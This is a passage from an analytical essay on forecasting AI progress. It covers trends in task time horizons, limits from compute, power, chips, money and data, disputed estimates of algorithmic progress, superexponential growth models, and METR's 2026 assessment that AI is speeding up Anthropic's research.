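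Extrapolation is more reliable when growth comes from many small improvements than from a few large ones. Suppose improvements arrive independently and at random. If large ones arrive once every five years on average, the chance of none in the next five years is 37%. If small ones average 20 every five years, the number in a five-year period will usually fall between 11 and 29, and total growth will look smooth even though nobody can predict any single improvement. Ge and colleagues say that their two components could in principle be split into parts such as data engineering, training algorithms and network architecture, but too little is public about leading models to do so.

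At the coarser level, there have been too few large components to establish how often they arrive. If we count the scaling of base models and the introduction of reasoning, there have been two in the seven years since 2019. If such components arrive at random, a 95% confidence interval for the average gap between them runs from about one year to 29 years, so there is almost no statistical support for relying on the next one to arrive on time.

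Assuming independence is also generous, because AI improvements draw on the same researchers, chips and budgets and could all slow together. The airspeed record stopped rising this way, when the money and demand for a faster aircraft of that class ran out. Alexander thinks an engineer and an economist could have foreseen this by studying the technology and the incentives, whereas AI forecasters don't know how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages.

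Measuring components separately would give the most useful evidence. Evaluators could test successive AI models with reasoning switched on and off, where developers allow it, and see which part of the gain is shrinking. If the gain from reasoning flattened while overall growth stayed on its old line, another source of improvement would have replaced it, which would support treating breakthroughs as a trend. If overall growth slowed at the same time and didn't recover, the case for a ceiling would be stronger. If the doubling time lengthened from four months to six, time horizons after a year would be half as long as the old trend predicted. METR's usual error on one model is about that large, so confirming the slowdown would take several models.

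Work outside the official record can give earlier warning. In October 1941, a secret German rocket plane, the Me 163, flew at 1,004 km/h, when the official airspeed record was 755 km/h. The official record didn't pass that speed until August 1947. Someone who knew of the secret flights would have had almost six years' notice that aircraft could fly faster than propellers allowed. For AI, the equivalent would be an unreleased method that already produces large gains in small experiments and keeps doing so as developers scale it up. If developers found only small refinements of existing methods, at rising cost, a slowdown would be more likely.

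## Estimating the room for growth from compute, data and algorithms

A forecaster can predict how fast the inputs to AI will grow and convert that growth into capability, instead of extending a curve of results. The main inputs are compute (the calculation that developers use to build and run models), data, and researchers' skill in using both. This method requires several extrapolations instead of one, but anyone can check power stations, chip factories and company accounts for signs of a limit, whereas METR's chart provides no comparable evidence.

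### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, it has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much capability developers get from each operation. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from February 2026, Anson Ho explains that researchers combine the two as effective compute:

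effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

If compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Better training data counts towards efficiency here, even when the algorithms haven't changed.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law relates the resources used to train a model to its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls smoothly towards a floor, and the excess above that floor is roughly proportional to C^(−κ), where C is effective compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses κ = 0.063. With that exponent, ten times as much effective compute removes 13.5% of the excess loss, and halving the excess requires about 60,000 times as much. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, that increase would take about four years.

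The law doesn't predict which tasks a model with a given loss can do. That takes a second relationship, fitted to test results. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates one for time horizons, using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and each tenfold increase in compute lengthened the horizon about 2.8-fold. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and many of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

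Such a fit, like any extrapolated trend, misses tasks that no AI can yet do. For those, Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, suggests starting from the human brain, whose computing power he puts at 10^15 FLOP per second, or 10^24 FLOP over the first 30 years of life. The training compute of leading models had passed this 30-year total about two years before he wrote, so he concludes that they still lacked a good enough algorithm. He assumes that the compute needed to find one is equally likely to be of any order of magnitude between the amount developers had already used (10^26 to 10^30 FLOP) and 10^45 FLOP, an upper limit on the computation in evolution.

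If cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of success. Erdil rounds this to 20% and then halves it to allow for errors in the model. The result depends heavily on the upper limit. With a limit of 10^35, the same calculation would give 33% to 60% before halving.

### Power and chips

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. It forecast that power would be the first constraint and chip manufacturing the second. The Decoder reported the study's power estimates as 1 to 5 gigawatts for a training run in one location and 2 to 45 gigawatts for a run spread over several locations.

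*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, replaced that study in 2025. It projects runs with 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time and finds no single compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. A white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, estimates that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to a copy of its summary on the Longterm Wiki. World electricity supply is a more distant limit, since *AI in 2030* puts AI data centres at 1.2% of global demand in one passage and over 2% in another.

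Individual companies could reach limits on their growth sooner. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and that OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Three more years at that pace would bring OpenAI to almost 190 gigawatts, well over a third of average electricity use in the United States. Its capacity growth therefore has to slow by about 2030, even if nothing goes wrong before then.

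Chip supply puts a similar time limit on the growth of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. The total stock has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but its growth will slow to 2.5-fold a year if additions keep growing at that rate.

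Training runs have been growing faster than the stock of chips, which is possible only because each run uses a small share of the stock, about 2.5% according to *AI in 2030*. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the stock grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year, from 2.5% in 2025 to 80% in 2030. Growth in training compute would soon have to slow to the pace of chip production, unless developers made runs last longer.

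Construction times might slow growth earlier. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five. Investors want to see a return from one stage before they pay for the next. The essay therefore estimates that each tenfold increase in scale will add about a year of delay, which would postpone a trillion-dollar cluster at OpenAI from about 2030 to about 2035. Its closing discussion puts the added delay at eight months instead, so the size of the effect is uncertain even within the essay.

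### Money

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for much of the new capacity. Epoch AI finds that their combined capital spending is growing by about 70% a year and their cash from operations by 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle has already passed that point, and Microsoft wouldn't reach it until the third quarter of 2028.

All five companies are profitable and can draw on savings, borrow or issue shares, so the crossover isn't a hard limit. But two years after it, spending would be 1.9 times operating cash flow, and almost half would need other funding.

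Analysts expect growth in hyperscalers' capital spending to slow. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If this is right, from 2028 compute will grow only about as fast as chips become cheaper. But these forecasts have been poor even at short range. The consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

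### Data and researchers

A summary of Epoch AI's work on the Longterm Wiki puts the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. *AI in 2030* reports that training datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year, and expects images, video and synthetic data (generated by AI models) to make up for the shortage of text. A more pessimistic forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that there may be too little text even for models trained with 2026 levels of compute. It also points out that a scaling law can still hold after developers run out of the data they need to exploit it.

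Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answers, so a data shortage may affect coding and mathematics much later than it affects fields that depend on judgment.

The number of researchers grows more slowly than any of these. Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, doubling about every 18 months. It is unclear when labour would become the main constraint, partly because AI may take over some of the work.

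### If compute stopped growing

Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year, that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, and that the horizon doubles every four months. If compute then stays constant and algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, as before, the new doubling time is

4 months × (ln 5 + ln a)/ln a.

The table also shows a milder case, in which compute growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of new chip capacity.

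| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Doubling time if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.4 months | 9.9 months |
| 10-fold | 4.9 months | 6.8 months |
| 16-fold | 4.8 months | 6.3 months |

At the original pace, models would take 15 months to go from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to a horizon of one working month. If compute stopped growing, they would take two years with 16-fold algorithmic progress and a little over three years with threefold progress. Stopping compute growth would thus seriously delay longer horizons but not prevent them, provided that algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

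If compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold, the horizon must have grown as effective compute to the power 0.77 to double every four months. If algorithms improved 16-fold a year, the power was 0.47. Whitfill and colleagues measured a power of about 0.45, which favours the higher rate of algorithmic progress. With that power, algorithms would have to improve almost 20-fold a year to produce a four-month doubling time. But the study covered older and mostly small models, and the relationship may be steeper for models that reason.

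### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. The most cited estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, is threefold. It covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. For each level of capability, it tracks how the smallest amount of compute used to reach that level fell over time. The median rate was 16-fold a year, while a weighted average of the same rates was 60-fold, almost four times as high.

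Matching an existing capability is also easier than reaching a new one. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the usual estimates of efficiency gains don't count the large model's compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT model's capabilities with 3% of its compute. That counts as a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but it would not have helped anyone build BERT.

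Data on compute and capability are sparse, so one pair of models can dominate a trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. If that pace held for a year, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but rely on stronger assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that every company had equally good software at any given date. Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate.

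*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes another source of error, which involves the same trade-off as the compute example. If researchers overestimate how much extra compute improves capability, they will underestimate how much software contributed to the gains they observe. The paper estimated a fivefold yearly gain based on the LLaMA models and a fourfold gain based on LLaMA 2, but the interval for the LLaMA 2 estimate ran from no gain to tenfold.

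Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress between about threefold and fourfold a year, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last measures the price of running a model to a given benchmark score rather than the compute needed to train it, so it doesn't confirm Epoch AI's estimate.

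Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. He says this estimate might change from one day to the next, and the evidence does seem that unsettled.

### Algorithms that depend on compute

The compute example assumes that algorithms would keep improving if compute stopped growing. This may be wrong, because some algorithms are much more useful at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In its experiments, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of over 20,000-fold. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale.

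Much of what looks like continual invention may thus come from running one invention with increasing amounts of compute. The evidence is thin, because the largest experiments used 10^18 FLOP and the conclusion is about models trained with 100,000 times as much. Better data could also account for much of the progress, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and some of those gains might not depend on more compute.

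If algorithmic progress depends partly on growing scale, a slowdown in compute would slow it too. Suppose that algorithms appear to improve threefold a year, but that half of this improvement, on a logarithmic scale, comes from growing scale. If compute stopped growing, the improvement would fall to about 1.7-fold a year, and the doubling time would rise from about 7.6 months to 15.

Compute also limits how many new ideas researchers can test. Whitfill and colleagues describe this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

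dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. A positive β means that percentage gains become harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ sets how much more experiments help. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen a four-month doubling time to eight.

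If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would slow down. Suppose that algorithms had been improving threefold a year while experimental compute grew fivefold, and that λ is 1, so that twice as many experiments make progress twice as fast. Five years later, algorithms would be 4.5 times as efficient as when compute stopped growing, compared with 243 times if the old pace had continued. Time horizons would have doubled fewer than two times instead of six.

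Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model then puts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer for more distant thresholds because more of the growth towards them comes after the slowdown. When the researchers allowed for the flattening they had seen in the largest models, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

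The model assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, which rules out AI speeding up its own development without more chips. If human researchers are added to the model, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### How input forecasts have done

Recent growth may not fit the rule that horizons grow in proportion to compute. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate. If horizons now double every four months, compute should be growing about eightfold a year under this rule, but Epoch AI expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity to grow about fourfold in 2026.

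A temporary shift towards reinforcement learning might explain the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic claimed in early 2025 that they could keep scaling up this kind of training at the same rate for at most one or two years. If so, horizon growth should slow by early 2027.

Training compute alone has been a poor guide to capability. According to a September 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on later stages of training with a smaller model. Ho also observes that capabilities improved over the year before his essay with little growth in training compute. A forecaster who assumed that algorithms would stay the same would have predicted stagnation.

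A similar mistake affected Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which compares the compute needed for human-level AI with the compute used by the brain and other biological processes. Its original median date was around 2050. Ho cites Scott Alexander's argument that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. The true date is still unknown, but Cotra has since moved her estimate to the 2030s.

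Forecasts of the inputs have been more accurate. *AI in 2030* projected that installed AI computing capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that it had grown 2.6-fold in a year. But the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same period, so the projection would have underestimated the growth in how much work the installed chips could do.

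The predicted slowdown from longer construction times has not yet appeared in companies' budgets. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made that prediction. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Construction delays should matter more at larger scales, so these figures are stronger evidence against the predicted timing than against the claim that longer construction times slow growth.

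*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), judges that trends in compute are useful for prediction, but notes that nobody has independently validated the influential models that convert compute into dates for advanced AI. The conversion is the weak point, because an error in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress can outweigh the accuracy gained from years of careful work on power and chips.

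## Growth that speeds itself up

AI models now do some of the research that produces their successors. If better models make that research faster, each doubling of capability may take less time than the one before. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart would then give forecasts that are too low, even though the line fits past data well.

### What a small change in each doubling does

Start from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours and suppose that the next doubling takes four months. A distant threshold is 125 working years, or 250,000 hours, which is 14.3 doublings away. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

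D(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

months. The table compares a constant pace with doublings that shrink or lengthen by 10% each time.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Months to a working month (167 hours) | Months to a working year (2,000 hours) | Months to 125 working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 13 | 22 | 31 |
| Same length | 15 | 30 | 57 |
| 10% longer | 17 | 41 | 117 |

The choice barely changes the date for month-long tasks, but it moves the date for 125-year tasks by more than seven years. Two or three doublings are too few to detect a 10% change when the error bars on each horizon extend a factor of two in either direction.

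With 10% shrinkage, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, but this is a weaker objection to the early date than it seems. If doublings could never take less than two months, the horizon would stay finite, and AI would reach 125-year tasks only five months later, after 36 months instead of 31.

### How strong the feedback has to be

A simple way to describe feedback is to let the growth rate depend on the level already reached:

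y' = k·y^(1+ε).

When ε = 0, y grows exponentially. If ε is positive, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the last, and y becomes infinite at a finite date, called a singularity. If ε is negative, doublings get longer and y stays finite at every date. The 10% shrinkage in the table corresponds to ε = 0.15, so the feedback doesn't have to be large to produce a singularity.

Whether ε is positive for AI depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the research effort, but further improvements get harder to find. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, described both effects in a September 2023 talk to Anthropic's staff, transcribed as *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*. He guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. He thought that AI able to do all AI research might speed up software progress perhaps tenfold, unless diminishing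 returns or other bottlenecks prevented it.

The research equation that Whitfill and colleagues used, dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ, can express the same conflict. Let E now stand for all research effort, from people, AI and experiments together. If E grows in proportion to A^m because better AI does more of the work, then

ε = λm − β.

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ how much extra effort helps, and m how much effort each improvement in AI adds. With the number of chips and staff fixed, progress accelerates only if λm is greater than β. If β is 1, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last when λm is 1.2, and 15% more when λm is 0.8.

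Feedback below that level still speeds progress up as long as chips and staff keep growing. Growth then settles at

1/(1 − λm/β)

times the rate it would have had without any feedback. A loop half as strong as it needs to be would eventually double the pace of progress and then hold it there. The chart would show a kink followed by a steeper straight line, and growth would still slow if the supply of new chips did. A doubling of the pace is therefore compatible with a loop that will run away and with one that never will. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham addressed this question in a METR note of July 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which introduced a paper modelling whether such feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

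### The population equation of 1960

The best-known superexponential forecast is about people. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years with the equation

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. Population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, and the title of their article in *Science* gave the date as Friday, November 13, 2026. They also had a mechanism. People cooperate, so a larger population can support faster growth, which corresponds to an ε of about 1. The date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

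World population stayed above the equation's curve until about 1995, so for 35 years anyone who compared only the totals would have found the forecast slightly too low. But population growth had peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, and by the mid-1970s it was slower than the equation required. The growth rate therefore showed the error about 20 years before the total did. A similar check for AI would track doubling times rather than whether the newest model lies on the curve.

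The mechanism broke down because richer and better-educated families chose to have fewer children, so a larger and more productive population no longer meant faster growth. No one could have predicted this from the earlier data alone, much as no one can tell from early data where a sigmoid will level off.

### The AI Futures Project's model

Some forecasters expect superexponential growth in time horizons even without faster research, because the scale has no upper limit. METR calls this a good argument in its January note on time horizons. Todd argues more concretely in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. Neither argument includes a date for when growth would start to steepen.

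The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, included this shape in its first model. In one version, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which argued that theory and METR's past data gave little support for that curve. Titotal also objected that the current horizon barely affected the forecast. The example above has the same property. If today's best model had a horizon of one second instead of 12 hours, and each doubling still took 10% less time than the last, AI would reach 125-year tasks only seven months later, in 38 months instead of 31. If every doubling took the same time, the delay would be about five years.

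Extending the curve backwards supports the point about past data. Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, seven years after the release of GPT-2, which had a horizon of roughly two seconds. If the doubling time shrinks by 10% with each doubling, the curve puts the two-second horizon almost 12 years before Opus 4.6. A constant four-month doubling time puts it just under five years before. Shrinkage of 5% comes within a few months of the actual date, but a trend that changed slope around 2024 would fit the same two points, so the match doesn't prove that doubling times have been shrinking steadily.

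Eli Lifland, replying for the AI Futures Project, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. He defended its superexponential shape, arguing that AI would at some point be able to do tasks of any length. In December 2025, the group replaced the model. The group's new forecast dates were later, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less in the period before coding was fully automated.

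In the new AI Futures Model, AI first automates coding, then research taste (judgment about which experiments are worth running), and finally improves itself at an increasing pace in an intelligence explosion. Time horizons in the model grow with effective compute rather than directly with time. A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor sets how much harder each doubling is than the last. A value below 1 makes successive doublings easier and growth superexponential. According to METR's January note, changing this parameter alone can put the arrival of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to estimate it.

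An automated coder, in this model, is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The estimate of the current doubling time had fallen from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, largely because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated pace, even if AI improves no faster.

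By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, considered the horizon a weak basis for forecasts. They weren't sure that any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder, and people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate the doubling time of the part of the uplift above 1 and extend that trend to the level an automated coder would provide. This method avoids the dispute over the shape of the horizon trend, but uplift is hard to measure because engineers are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI.

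### Whether Anthropic's progress is faster

Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence about the loop from inside an AI company. METR staff then worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They put in the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

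METR judges that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence is an estimated 1.9-fold speedup on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the confidence interval for that estimate assumes a single method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

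A single jump could also explain part of the result. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter replotted METR's graph and found that a one-off gain when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit quite well. METR argues against a jump with no change in slope. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a jump alone was a defensible reading of the public models but that the unreleased ones rule it out. The case for a steeper slope therefore depends heavily on those few recent models.

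Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report METR's caution that the acceleration may apply only to work that a program or language model can grade. In September, Ramez Naam questioned whether an intelligence explosion was happening, because he saw no improvement in how OpenAI's models handled the company's real research tasks. OpenAI's October figures weaken that objection, because the success rate on tasks of two to four hours had doubled since March. But that doubling doesn't show that improvement has sped up.

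METR could also be underestimating the acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, gives METR's reasons: some growth rates may have risen again recently, and AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

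Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can't check most of this. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

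Some acceleration is likely, since nearly every analysis points to it and the people with the most data believe it. A twofold acceleration is much less certain.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. This estimate is based partly on redacted evidence, so outsiders have to rely on less direct indications.

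The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. These numbers come from informal polls and interviews, and people can finish far more work without advancing the research by the same factor.

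Analysts also disagree about how much extra labour is needed to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up each researcher's work fivefold would be enough, and estimates that the AI Futures Model would require about eightfold. Anthropic had put the requirement at roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which the Redwood piece interprets as about fortyfold. If the speed of progress rises as a power of labour, a genuine 12-fold increase in labour would make progress 2.9 times as fast on the Redwood figure, 2.3 times on the AI Futures figure and 1.6 times on Anthropic's. All three results fall within METR's range, so even a perfectly accurate survey would not show how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

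Code output gives a lower estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argued that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher produces. Others at METR disagree. Eight times the code would double research output if, for example, output were proportional to the cube root of code and depended on other work for the rest. But under the three conversions above, doubling researchers' output would speed up progress by only 14% to 35%. Kwa's argument gives a minimum for an earlier period, so it doesn't contradict METR, but it doesn't establish a doubling of progress either.

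The best alternative explanation, from the pseudonymous blog post *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning as OpenAI, but a year later. On the ordinary Epoch index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which weren't good enough in 2024.

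This fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, and it would explain why adding other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. It explains the recent months less well if growth has kept steepening, because a single change of method should produce one kink and then a steady slope, while a growing contribution from AI should keep bending the line upwards. The public data are too sparse to distinguish the two explanations, and Anthropic redacted the details of the other causes.

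The distinction has practical consequences for Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Showing that automation is a plausible cause takes little evidence, and METR's is enough. Whether progress is twice as fast is more doubtful, particularly if 2024 and early 2025 were unusually slow for Anthropic.

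### Whether the speed-up will compound

The largest forecasting changes followed within days. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Assigning AI 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives this figure, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The new figure was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

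Using several methods, all the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
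| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extra research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |

The agreement among the five methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use the same few series from Anthropic. The earliest date also depends on runs that were very unlikely under the model. When an observation had less than a 4% chance under a model, one response is to keep only the runs that match it, but the surprise also makes it more likely that the observation is wrong or that the model has the wrong structure. If the true acceleration were 1.4-fold and AI caused 80% of it, AI alone would account for only about a 1.3-fold acceleration. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their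 model had been too slow but reached no firm conclusion.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, drew a more limited conclusion by dividing the loop into three stages. More capable AI has to produce more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to yield more capable AI. METR's findings considerably changed his view of how much labour better AI produces. He also became slightly more confident that effort yields progress, because some recent gains seemed to come more easily than before.

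Davidson changed his mind least about whether labour can substitute for compute. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless on its own. The doubling doesn't test the milder view that a shortage of chips for experiments will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and it doesn't rule out that many new algorithms work only at larger scales of training. Davidson is still unsure whether the loop will lead to an explosion, and is less confident of one than Lifland and colleagues are.

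METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several of them. METR's finding is meaningful evidence about those 12 months, but it doesn't show that doubling times will keep getting shorter.

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes the possibility seriously but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are treating it as the default. This more cautious view seems to fit the present evidence better, because we can't tell from one measured change in speed whether the speed will change again.

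Another assessment in spring 2027 could help show whether the loop can sustain itself. Lifland and colleagues also tried assuming that AI was progressing 1.2 times as fast in May 2026. If the part above 1 grew from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November and kept multiplying at that rate, AI would be progressing about 3.5 times as fast by May 2027. If the loop is too weak to sustain itself, the figure could instead be near 2. METR's current range, from 1.3 to 3, is wider than the gap between those two outcomes, so the next estimate would have to be considerably more precise to distinguish them.

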